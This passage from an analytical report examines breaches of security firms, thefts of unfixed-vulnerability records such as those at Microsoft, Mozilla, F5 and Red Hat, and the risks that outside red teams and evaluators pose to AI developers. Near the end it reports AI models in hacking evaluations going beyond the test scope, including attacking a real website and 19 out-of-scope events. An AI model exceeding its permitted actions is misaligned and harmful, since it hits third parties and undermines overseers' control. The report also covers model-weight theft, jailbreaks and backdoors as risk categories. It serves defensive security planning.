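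1Password, which had been the first to notice the Okta break-in, was itself breached in November 2026. An unknown attacker got into an employee's GitHub account, copied source code and used the account to put malicious code onto the company's servers. The Hacker News' *1Password Hacked, Customer Data and Source Code Stolen in GitHub Account Breach* (2026) reported that the code downloaded customers' names, email addresses and account details. It also collected tokens from links that 1Password emails to people who are joining or recovering an account. The company said the tokens alone could not open an account, and it notified the small number of users affected.

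The attacker did not get the passwords that customers store with 1Password. Each customer's device encrypts them with keys that the company never holds, so even someone who controls its servers cannot read them. This design protected customers better than quick detection could have, and other firms that store clients' secrets could often copy it. That is harder for a firm whose staff must read the secrets to do their jobs, as a red team does when writing its report.

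### Who is missing from the record

It is impossible to tell from these cases how often intruders succeed against security firms, because nobody knows how many firms they have tried, and a firm appears in the record only if the break-in is detected and made public. SentinelOne wrote that talking about being a target was "practically taboo" for a security company. Uren could not recall any earlier firm describing the whole range of threats it faced. If Jaime Blasco's unproven claim about the years around 2012 was right, several large firms kept quiet then.

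The larger problem is detection, since several of the known victims found out only because an outsider happened to notice. Mimecast and Malwarebytes learned of the intrusions from Microsoft, Okta from its customers, and CrowdSec from a leak. Microsoft could see the misuse because it took place in Microsoft's own cloud, and would have seen nothing at a firm that ran its own mail server. Other security firms have very probably been breached without knowing it.

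The firms that disclose attacks are also unrepresentative, since most are large companies with full-time security teams and many are publicly traded. Since December 2023, US rules have required listed companies to disclose a serious break-in within four business days of deciding that it is serious. A privately owned consultancy with 30 staff does not have to tell the public and is less likely to notice an intruder. Cloudflare's ten days from first probe to eviction are therefore a poor guide to how such a consultancy would do. Failed attacks may also get too much publicity, because they reflect well on the firm that describes them. SentinelOne's statement that nobody got in rests on its own investigation, whereas Cloudflare had CrowdStrike check its findings.

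Some kinds of theft probably also come to light more often than others. A thief who uses a stolen token has to log in somewhere, and the customer may notice, as 1Password did. A spy who only reads a firm's research leaves nothing for a customer to find. Stolen records of weaknesses, such as those F5 and Red Hat lost in 2025, are also hard to trace, because a client later attacked through a recorded weakness has little reason to suspect a leak at the firm that recorded it.

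## Thefts of records of unfixed weaknesses

For an AI developer that hires a private red team, theft of the team's findings is a greater risk than theft of its tools. None of the well-known thefts from security firms has exposed such findings, but other organisations have lost similar records. Since 2013, intruders have gained access to software makers' lists of unfixed flaws, a US agency's files on weak points at chemical plants, and a consultancy's reports on its clients' networks. They did not copy everything they could access, and only a few of the copied records have been linked to a later attack.

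### Microsoft's bug database, 2013

Early in 2013, Microsoft found that intruders had broken into the internal database where it tracked flaws in its own software, but it did not tell the public. Five former employees later described the theft to Reuters (Menn, 2017, *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack in 2013*). Microsoft declined to discuss the theft.

The intruders belonged to a skilled group that had also broken into Apple, Facebook and Twitter. They used a flaw in Java, a common programming language, to infect employees' Macs, and moved from there into the companies' networks. Researchers disagree on whether a government backs the group. The database described critical flaws in Windows and other widely used programs that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and the former employees said little more than a password protected it. One of them said Microsoft "absolutely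 discovered that bugs had been taken", but the number of stolen bugs has never been made public.

Microsoft then tried to find out whether anyone was using the stolen information. It compared the dates of break-ins at other organisations around that time with the dates on which each flaw was entered in the database and fixed. Attackers who used a flaw before Microsoft recorded it must have learned of it some other way. But if they used it while it was in the database and still unfixed, Microsoft could not tell from the dates whether they had stolen the information or found the flaw themselves. According to the former employees, some flaws from the database were used in later attacks. Microsoft concluded that the attackers could have learned of them elsewhere.

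Three of the five thought the study had too little data to be conclusive. Microsoft relied on automatic crash reports, but sophisticated attacks seldom cause crashes, and organisations with sensitive machines are the least likely to allow such reports. The study was therefore least able to detect attacks by spies, who had the most use for the database.

Even so, its conclusion helped Microsoft justify not disclosing the theft. In February 2013 the company had announced that malware had infected a small number of its computers and that it had no evidence of any effect on customer data, but it did not mention the database. Eric Rosenbach and Mark Weatherford, then senior officials at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, told Reuters they had not known about the theft.

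A public warning might have done customers little good, because there were no fixes yet for them to install. A private warning to the government could have helped more, since Microsoft probably saw few crash reports from the government's most sensitive networks. The former employees thought Microsoft had fixed the flaws within months. Microsoft also cut the database off from the rest of its network and required a second proof of identity to open it.

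### Mozilla's Bugzilla, 2015

Mozilla, the non-profit that develops the Firefox browser, was much more open about a similar theft. It records flaws in a system called Bugzilla, where most records are public but only certain users can open those that deal with security. An attacker got into one such user's account, probably because the user had reused the password on another website, which leaked it. Mozilla's FAQ *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) dates the first confirmed access to September 2014 and mentions signs of access a year earlier.

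Bugzilla logged which records the attacker opened and when, so Mozilla could count them and work out how long each severe flaw stayed unfixed afterwards.

| What the attacker read about | Records |
|---|---|
| Matters restricted for reasons other than software security | 110 |
| Minor flaws | 22 |
| Severe flaws that Mozilla had already fixed | 43 |
| Severe flaws that Mozilla fixed less than 7 days later | 2 |
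| Severe flaws that Mozilla fixed 7 to 36 days later | 5 |
| Severe flaws that Mozilla fixed 131, 157 and 335 days later | 3 |
| Total | 185 |

Of the 53 severe flaws, 43 (81 per cent) were probably useless to the attacker, because the current version of Firefox no longer had them. The other ten made up only 5 per cent of everything the attacker read. Most of the danger came from three flaws that Mozilla was slow to fix. They were open for a total of 623 days, compared with at most 194 days for the seven that Mozilla fixed within 36 days.

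But the one flaw that Mozilla linked to an attack was among the seven it fixed within 36 days. Someone used it to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a news site in Russia, and Mozilla released a fix on 6 August 2015. Mozilla said in a blog post that it believed the attacker had learned of the flaw from Bugzilla. It did not say why, and someone else could have found the flaw independently. Mozilla had no sign that anyone had used the other nine flaws, and by 27 August it had fixed every flaw the attacker could have used.

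These are the best public figures on how useful a stolen list of flaws remains once its owner starts fixing them. According to Mozilla, the attacker used one of the 53 severe flaws, which was among the ten still open. The true number may be higher, since Mozilla could count only the attacks that were discovered, and a single case can't give a reliable rate. Mozilla also didn't say how many of the 22 minor flaws were open, and attackers can sometimes combine minor flaws into a serious attack.

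A red team's client would probably fare worse than Mozilla if its report were stolen. Firefox normally updates itself, so a fix reaches most users quickly, whereas WannaCry spread through machines whose owners had not installed a fix that had been available for two months. Mozilla had also already fixed many of the flaws recorded in Bugzilla, because it was partly an archive. A client has usually fixed almost none of the flaws in a red team's report when the report arrives.

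### Chemical plants' weak points, 2024

From 2007 until July 2023, companies that held certain dangerous chemicals had to report them to the US government through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. High-risk plants also had to submit an assessment of their weaknesses and a security plan, which covered computer security as well as fences, locks and alarms. CISA, the agency whose red team attacked the infrastructure operator, ran the system.

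In January 2024 an intruder got into the system's Ivanti remote-access device, installed a web shell, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed the intrusion on 26 January, three days after it began, and immediately took the system offline.

CISA (2024) told the companies in a letter dated 20 June that the intruder might have had access to their assessments and plans. Its investigation had found no sign that the intruder got past the Ivanti device or copied any data. CISA had encrypted the records and said someone with the intruder's kind of access could not see the keys. CISA's assurance is broader than the one FireEye gave its clients. But all the investigators CISA mentioned worked for it or its parent department, so no outsider is known to have checked their findings.

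In its *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, CISA warned people about a possible theft, although it did not think one had happened. It explained that it was doing so because the intrusion had potentially put enough people and organisations at risk to count as a major incident under federal law.

CISA warned the plants almost five months after the intrusion and gave them little to act on. It advised them to keep up their security, deal with weaknesses in the normal way and change any passwords that people had used elsewhere. This would not have been enough if the intruder had copied the assessments. A plant cannot move its fences and alarms as easily as Mozilla can update Firefox, so a description of them can stay accurate for years. CISA also still held records up to 16 years old, although Congress had let the programme lapse six months before the intrusion.

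### F5's undisclosed flaws, 2025

The Seattle-based company F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of products that direct traffic to an organisation's applications and control who can use them. Senator Bill Cassidy wrote in a letter to F5 that 85 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, used F5. A flaw in BIG-IP can therefore give an attacker a way into many important networks.

According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the company learned on 9 August 2025 that state hackers had broken into its systems. They had long-term access to the system where F5 developed BIG-IP and to one where its engineers shared knowledge. They copied parts of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working on. Some of the files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. F5 named no country, but Bloomberg's *Chinese Hackers Blamed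 for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) cited people familiar with the matter who blamed China. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reported that the hackers had access for at least 12 months, which could have let them read about new flaws as engineers recorded them.

F5 disclosed the theft on 15 October, 67 days after learning of it. The Justice Department had decided on 12 September that a delay was warranted. F5 used the time to write fixes, and it told investors on a call transcribed by AlphaStreet that it had prioritized all the undisclosed high-severity flaws in BIG-IP. It published the fixes when it announced the theft. In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, reported 24,000 downloads within a week.

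There was a good argument for waiting. An early announcement would have told customers about flaws they could not yet fix, and might have pushed the intruders to use them quickly. But in October F5 also advised customers to keep the controls of their BIG-IP equipment off the public internet, which they could have done in August without new software if they had known there was a reason to hurry.

On the day of the announcement, CISA ordered federal agencies to act. It warned that the source code could give the intruders a "technical advantage", according to the text reproduced in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025). But F5 said it had seen nobody exploiting the flaws described in the stolen records, and that it knew of no undisclosed flaw that was critical or would let an attacker run code on a customer's machine.

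F5 underestimated at least one of the flaws it fixed in October. The flaw was in the part of BIG-IP that manages users' access, and F5 had thought attackers could use it only to disrupt the service. NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) gives its original severity as 7.5 out of 10. In March 2026 F5 learned that attackers were using it to run their own code without logging in, and raised the score to 9.8. The October fix also prevented this.

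Nobody has shown that these attackers used the stolen records. Beazley Security, an insurer's security arm, inferred in *Critical Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation in F5 BIG-IP APM (CVE-2025-53521)* that they probably had. The inference is reasonable. F5's *BigIP APM Vulnerability* (2025), the official entry for the flaw, lists it as an internal discovery, and F5 had said that its October updates covered the high-severity flaws in the stolen information. This flaw may well have been one of them. But once the fix was out, attackers could also have found the flaw without the stolen records, by comparing the old software with the new.

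F5 did not say in its advisory when the attacks began. An attack before 15 October would be strong evidence of a link to the theft, but a later one could have come from anybody. Customers may have trouble finding out when they were attacked, because the attackers ran web shells in memory and tampered with the program that checks BIG-IP for changes.

The case is awkward for any firm that tries to reassure its clients after a theft. F5 had judged the danger by its own severity ratings, and its engineers had underrated the flaw. A thief who also had the source code could study the flaw and realize it was more serious than they had thought.

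Source code also stays useful after the owner has fixed every flaw on the stolen list, because a thief can search it for new ones. In September 2026 attackers were exploiting another flaw, also scored 9.8, in the same part of BIG-IP. Machines with the October 2025 fixes were vulnerable too. The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reported that F5 and CISA did not identify the attackers in their entries for the flaw, so any connection with the theft is a guess.

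### Red Hat's client reports, 2025

The closest public parallel to the loss of a red team's findings is a theft from the consultants at Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM. They kept material from their projects on a server running GitLab, a program for storing and sharing code. In early October 2025 Red Hat confirmed that someone had broken into the server and, according to its *Security update*, "accessed and copied some data". Red Hat had no reason to think that the theft affected its products.

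The extortion group Crimson Collective claimed to have taken far more than Red Hat confirmed. Techzine's *What we know so far about Red Hat’s GitLab instance breach* gives the claim as nearly 570 gigabytes from 28,000 projects, and cites a report that the stolen data included about 800 customer engagement reports. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, so these figures are best treated as an upper limit. It is unclear whether anyone has used the engagement reports to break into a client's systems.

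Such reports can contain authentication tokens, system settings and details of a client's network (Verma, 2025, *Red Hat Confirms Security Breach of GitLab Instance*). Unlike red-team findings, they were not written to record a successful attack. A thief can learn from one how the network is laid out but still has to find a way in, unless the report includes a working token. A client can cancel a token within minutes of hearing about the theft, but rebuilding a network takes far longer, and few clients would do it because of one stolen report.

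Red Hat's clients at least heard about the theft quickly, because extortionists need publicity, whereas a spy service that copied the same reports would have kept the theft secret.

### Microsoft's early warnings, 2012 and 2025

Microsoft also shares details of unfixed flaws with selected security firms through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). It does so shortly before releasing each fix, so that the firms' products can block attacks from the first day. If one of those firms passes the details on, an attacker can get them without breaking into anything.

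In 2012, information that Microsoft had given its partners about a flaw in Windows' remote desktop service probably leaked. Code for exploiting the flaw appeared online within days of the fix and seemed to match that information. Microsoft then expelled one of the partners, Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese maker of network-security equipment, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

A second suspected leak involved SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. In May 2025 a researcher at the Vietnamese company Viettel demonstrated a serious flaw in it at a hacking contest run by the security company Trend Micro. Microsoft released its first fix on 8 July. Attackers had begun probing SharePoint servers the day before, hours after some MAPP partners received the details, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint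 Flaws*. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro suspected a leak from the programme. In SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*, he said partners get their first details two weeks before a fix. Both accounts can be right if Microsoft sends the details in batches.

The timing suggests a leak, because attackers often work out a flaw by studying the fix, and no fix was available on 7 July. But people at Viettel, Trend Micro and Microsoft had known about the flaw since May, and a capable group could have found it without help. According to a Bloomberg report in Outlook Business, *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, Microsoft investigated whether MAPP had leaked. The company does not appear to have published a finding.

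It is much clearer what the attackers did with the SharePoint flaws. Microsoft attributed the attacks to three groups based in China, and its *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes one of them using the flaws to install ransomware. Windows Central reported that the targets included US federal and state agencies, universities and energy organisations. Microsoft had to issue emergency fixes.

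That August Microsoft reportedly stopped giving sample exploit code to partners in countries where companies must report flaws to the government, including China (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). Those partners would get only a general written description. This makes a leak less useful but also makes it harder for honest firms in those countries to protect their customers in time. A red team's client faces a similar choice when it decides how many of its own staff should see the full report. The people making the repairs need the details, but each copy is one more that somebody can steal or pass on.

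### What makes a stolen record dangerous

How long the weaknesses stay open matters a great deal, and attackers can work quickly. The Firefox flaw was open for no more than 36 days after the attacker read about it. If the SharePoint attackers had a leak from MAPP, they had it for at most two weeks before they started their attacks.

Many of a red team's findings take longer than that to fix. A vendor update could not have fixed the excessive account permissions or the exposed keys that CISA's testers used against the infrastructure operator. Anyone who stole that team's report would probably have had months to use it.

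The effect of a theft also depends on whether the record names a client who still has the weakness. An attacker could use Mozilla's records, which named nobody, against any Firefox user, but Mozilla could protect all of those users with one release. A red team's report describes a single organisation, and only that organisation can fix the weaknesses it lists. Most thieves would have no use for the report, but a spy service already interested in the organisation would save weeks of searching and be less likely to be detected.

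How quickly weaknesses are fixed also depends on who knows about the theft. A client that thinks its report is still secret will fix them in whatever order suits its budget. F5 hurried to fix its high-severity flaws once it knew that a state had read about them, but by then the intruders had been inside its systems for a long time. CISA, by contrast, found its intruder within three days.

When a red-team firm's reports are stolen, its clients need to know too. F5 had a reason to wait 67 days before telling its customers about its own theft, since it was writing the fixes itself. A red-team firm would seldom have that reason, because its clients must make the repairs and can start as soon as they hear. To warn the right clients, the firm must know whose reports the intruder opened. Mozilla could tell from its logs which records had been opened, but F5 was still going through the stolen files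 to identify the affected customers ten weeks after it discovered the theft.

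## Outside testers at AI developers

An AI developer would need such a warning more than most clients, because foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to want what it holds. It also has to trust the evaluators who test its models, the contractors who help train them, and any private red team hired to attack its networks. In 2026 one contractor's login reportedly let unauthorised people use a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and two testing organisations lost control of their test environments.

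### What a spy would want

The most obvious target is the model weights. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report cited estimates that training GPT-4 had cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than a cent per thousand words. A thief who copies the weights pays only to run the model, and can use it without anyone monitoring or restricting what it does.

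RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for defending against each group. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Testing that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Mandatory outside reviews |
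| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and the developer's own staff | Continuous penetration testing and an elite outside red team |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Testers with experience of such agencies; trial attempts to steal the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A search for zero-days and other critical flaws |

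In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

RAND recommends giving the outside red team access to the developer's designs and source code at SL3. But its list of 38 ways to steal weights also includes attacks on "vendors with access to information", which would include such a team. To address this, RAND says a supplier's security should match the developer's from SL3 upwards. A red-team firm working for a developer at SL4 would therefore have to withstand most operations by leading intelligence agencies. FireEye could not do that in 2020, and a small consultancy would find it much harder.

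Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe the most dangerous attacker in more detail. They wrote this first draft for a non-profit taskforce, with help from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. They assume an operation equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The operation lasts years and has up to $1 billion, along with infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Brad Smith guessed that a similar number of engineers worked on the SolarWinds campaign, but they had many victims.

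A state might make that effort because AI models could soon do AI research by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer whose models are close to that point. Such a developer would gain more from using its best model in-house than from selling access to it, and could use each model to help build a better one. Other states would want to copy the model or, failing that, to stop a rival from having it. The draft therefore covers sabotage as well as theft.

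Its main defence is to keep the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, inside enclaves with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The limit works because the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. At 100 kilobits per second, a thief would need about two and a half years to copy one terabyte. The limit would not protect a red team's report on how to reach the weights, because the same link could carry the report in a few minutes and the red-team firm would normally have its own copy.

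Developers also hold unpublished research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore argue that some methods are worth more than any single model, though only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use them. A state could supply all three, or pass the method to a company that has them.

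This research is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. The report lists 44 ways to get at it. Experts consulted for the report thought that even weak attackers could use many of the methods that involve people, such as drawing an employee into conversation. A red team would probably come across some of this research without looking for it. At an AI developer, home folders like those CISA's testers read could easily contain notes on unpublished methods.

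### Evaluators and network red teams

People in AI use "red-teaming" for two jobs, which makes public statements about it hard to interpret. An outside evaluator tests a model, for instance by checking whether it can help with a cyberattack or whether someone can get past its safeguards with prompts. METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute do this kind of work. A network red team, like those of FireEye and CISA, attacks the company that owns the model, including its computers, staff and buildings.

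The developer gives an evaluator an agreed amount of access to the model. A network red team may also receive inside information, but its job is to find out how much more access it can gain on its own.

The theft of an evaluator's findings would usually be less serious than the theft of a network red team's. A thief might learn how to get past a model's safeguards, but could use this only on a model they had access to, and the developer could strengthen the safeguards for every user at once. A network red team's findings could help a thief steal the model's weights, which nobody can recall once they have been copied.

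Evaluators who receive a model's weights can still cause the worst kind of loss, a leak of the model itself. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023 without adequate restrictions. The complete model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, without anyone having to break into Meta.

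Developers say much less about hiring people to attack their networks. OpenAI is an exception, having announced in 2025 that SpecterOps was carrying out simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. SpecterOps is the American firm behind BloodHound, a free mapping program, and one of FireEye's stolen tools collected data for that program. In April 2026 the firm named OpenAI among the organisations where it had gained years of experience "with red teams and defenders" (SpecterOps 2026). That wording could cover training and advice as well as attacks.

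Neither company appears to have published what the testers reached, how long they had access, or where SpecterOps keeps its reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers came close to OpenAI's weights. Most of this secrecy is sensible, since a description of the exercise would help real attackers. But the two companies have made public whose weaknesses SpecterOps has on file, which is the information the ECB's code names are meant to hide. A spy looking for a way into OpenAI could now target SpecterOps as well.

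### RUSI's access levels and risks

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, and 39 experts contributed, some of them from AI developers. The paper deals with evaluators, and borrows three access levels from earlier research:

- AL1, or black-box access, lets an evaluator put questions to a model and read its answers, with only basic documentation.
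- AL2, or grey-box access, adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. The evaluator may also be able to train the model further.
- AL3, or white-box access, includes the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

Giving evaluators more access allows a better test but creates more risk. The documents provided at AL3 can describe the developer's security, so even an evaluator may hold information that would help someone plan a break-in.

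The paper by Hurel and colleagues then sets out seven categories of risk. The last column of the table below applies them to a network red team and is not from the paper.

| Risk | What happens | How a network red team could add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An adversary copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Its report may describe a route to the weights |
| Capability reconstruction | An adversary learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model | It may copy research documents while looking for passwords |
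| Model manipulation | An adversary changes the model, for example by adding a hidden backdoor | Its access may let an intruder alter the weights |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | An adversary gets round the model's safeguards | It adds little, unless it reaches the systems that run them |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive material by mistake | Its staff may mislay a report or leave a server open |
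| Credential compromise | An adversary steals an outsider's login | It collects the developer's passwords and tokens |
| Access persistence | An outsider's access outlasts the work, and an adversary uses it | It may leave a backdoor behind |

Hurel and colleagues distinguish stolen credentials and lingering access from the other five risks because they make every other risk worse. A thief with an evaluator's login can do whatever the evaluator could do. If nobody ends the evaluator's access when the work is over, the thief has more time to find and use the login, and no legitimate user remains who might notice something odd. The web shell that let CISA's testers in was leftover access of this kind.

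Hurel and colleagues rate both risks as high for outsiders with access to a developer's computing infrastructure, and describe this access as the hardest to detect and revoke. A successful network red team has much the same access. The ratings are expert judgements, which they call indicative. Their example of lingering access, a folder that a contractor working on Anthropic's models had left open to the public, is a poor fit because it was an accidental exposure. The theft of Drift's tokens, their example of stolen credentials, is much better evidence.

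The paper covers the evaluation of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, but does not discuss teams hired to attack a developer's network. Its definitions seem to exclude such teams, because the access levels describe what a developer chooses to grant, whereas a network red team might start with less than AL1 and obtain the weights without being granted them. The list of risks also omits the theft of a record of the company's own weaknesses. Some of the recommended controls, such as logins that expire automatically, would also suit a network red team. But a developer that followed the paper closely could manage its evaluators carefully and still have no plan for what its red-team firm keeps.

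### From a security scanner to Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, a series of thefts that seems to have begun with a security company's software led to unauthorized users gaining access to one of Anthropic's most closely held models.

Aqua Security makes Trivy, a free program that checks other software for known flaws. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), researchers blamed a group called TeamPCP for a series of attacks on free software that reportedly started with Trivy. Aqua Security (2026) said the attackers had first obtained credentials. The company's early attempt to shut them out was incomplete, and they used the access they still had to distribute malicious files. This is a clearer example of the danger of lingering access than the one in RUSI's paper.

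The developers of LiteLLM, a free program that connects other software to AI services, ran Trivy automatically to check their code. The compromised scanner exposed a token for publishing LiteLLM on the site where programmers download it, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. On 24 March attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that searched a machine for passwords, keys and tokens and sent out what they found. The two versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM, which brought in Mandiant to help investigate, also believed that the attack had started with Trivy.

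Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, was among the victims. It recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). If LiteLLM's account is right, Mercor's breach traces back to Trivy, a tool for making software safer.

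It is less clear what the thieves got from Mercor. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had as much as four terabytes of the company's data and published samples that appeared to include staff messages and internal tickets. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* put the gang's claim at hundreds of gigabytes. Unconfirmed reports said the data revealed details of customers' secret AI projects. Mercor did not answer reporters' questions about the gang's claims. Meta paused its work with the company in response, according to a *Wired* report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026).

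Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, that April. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their defences first.

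A handful of people in a private Discord group were using Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's report of how they got access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, which SiliconANGLE (2026) described as a company that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials and guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices exposed in the Mercor breach. The thieves who stole RSA's seeds had likewise needed a supplier's login to use them against Lockheed.

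A person who spoke to Bloomberg gave this account and supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. The person said the group was still using the model regularly, but not for hacking. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. It had seen no sign that the activity had spread beyond the supplier or affected its own systems.

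On this evidence the group could use Mythos Preview but did not copy its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have done so already. He offered no evidence, and the group's success doesn't show this, because one member had a genuine login. But an intelligence service could also recruit such a person or steal their login. Lindner argued more convincingly that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access to the model, which made a leak almost inevitable.

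The case also bears on how a developer should judge what its suppliers know. A description of where Anthropic tended to put its models may have seemed harmless at Mercor, a training-data company. It became useful only when somebody also had a login. A network red team's findings contain far more such information, and often the logins too.

### Failures in the testers' own environments

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that tests run by two outside evaluators had reached real systems on the internet. Both evaluators were measuring how well AI models could hack and had set up imitation networks for the models to attack. OpenAI had let them test its models with some safeguards reduced, so that the results would show the models' full ability.

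Irregular, a company that specialises in such tests, meant to keep its imitation network separate from the internet but configured the environment wrongly. A model attacked a real website whose address happened to match the name of an invented target. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and notified those affected. It had found no effects beyond that site's own data, but its review was still under way.

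The AI Security Institute had connected its test to the internet so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which systems they could attack but did not specify how they could use the internet. The institute counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved a model or models from another developer. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI heard about it on 3 August.

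Nobody broke into either organisation, and OpenAI did not report the loss of any weights or findings. The incidents are still relevant to a developer choosing a red team, because specialists working with dangerous material made fairly ordinary mistakes. Irregular's was a configuration error that a red team would expect to find in a client's systems. A firm that connects the wrong system to the internet during a test could make the same mistake with the server that stores its reports.

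OpenAI said it would review how it works with outside testers, including how they handle credentials, how closely they monitor tests and how quickly they report incidents. OpenAI was referring to evaluators, but the same questions apply to network red teams.

### Security firms with restricted models

Spies might now also target security firms for their access to AI models with strong hacking ability. AI developers are giving vetted defenders early or less restricted access to these models. OpenAI introduced a vetting programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. SpecterOps says OpenAI named it in April as one of the first participants, along with CrowdStrike, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. In June SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had also joined OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security firms. OpenAI says these partners can use its most advanced cyber models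 in red-teaming, penetration testing and incident response for their customers. *Daybreak Defense Network* lists Check Point, Cisco and Cloudflare as examples of companies using OpenAI's cyber models.

Intruders have already targeted some of these firms, including Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, for other reasons. An intruder who got into such a firm today might also be able to use a model that its developer does not offer to the public. The Discord group reportedly used such a model through one contractor's login.

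In one respect, this kind of access is less useful to a thief than FireEye's tools were, because a developer can monitor how an account uses a model and close the account, whereas the SVR could keep its copies of the tools indefinitely. But a few weeks of access might be enough. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find hundreds of flaws, and a spy who found even one in the same way could keep using it long after losing the account. The value of access to a state also depends on how good the state's own models are.

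The firm's own work with the model is another target. A tester who uses a model to look for ways into a client's network has to give it details of that network, and the model's answers may amount to a draft of the findings. Anyone who took over the tester's account might be able to read both. If the developer stores the conversations, it also has a record of other companies' weaknesses, which gives spies another reason to break into the developer.

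SpecterOps is an attractive target for most of these reasons. It has said publicly that it has worked with OpenAI's red teams and defenders, has OpenAI's restricted models, and counts large companies and government agencies among its clients. Its position resembles FireEye's in 2020, though there is no sign that anyone has broken into it.

None of the 2026 incidents involved a state stealing a red team's findings about an AI developer, and Hurel and colleagues describe no such theft. This is only mildly reassuring, because their paper is about evaluators and they note that companies disclose little about incidents involving advanced models.

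## Whether a private red team makes an AI developer safer

Hiring a private red team gives an AI developer a chance to repair existing weaknesses that a spy might otherwise find first, but it also puts a list of those weaknesses on another company's computers. Whether the developer ends up safer depends mainly on how fast it makes repairs and how long the testers keep their copy of the list.

### The case for hiring outsiders

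People who work in a network every day stop noticing some of its flaws. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators of AI models can expose a company's blind spots because they bring different expertise and methods. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) makes the same argument for outside red teams, and adds that outside firms are likely to have more resources and more up-to-date skills.

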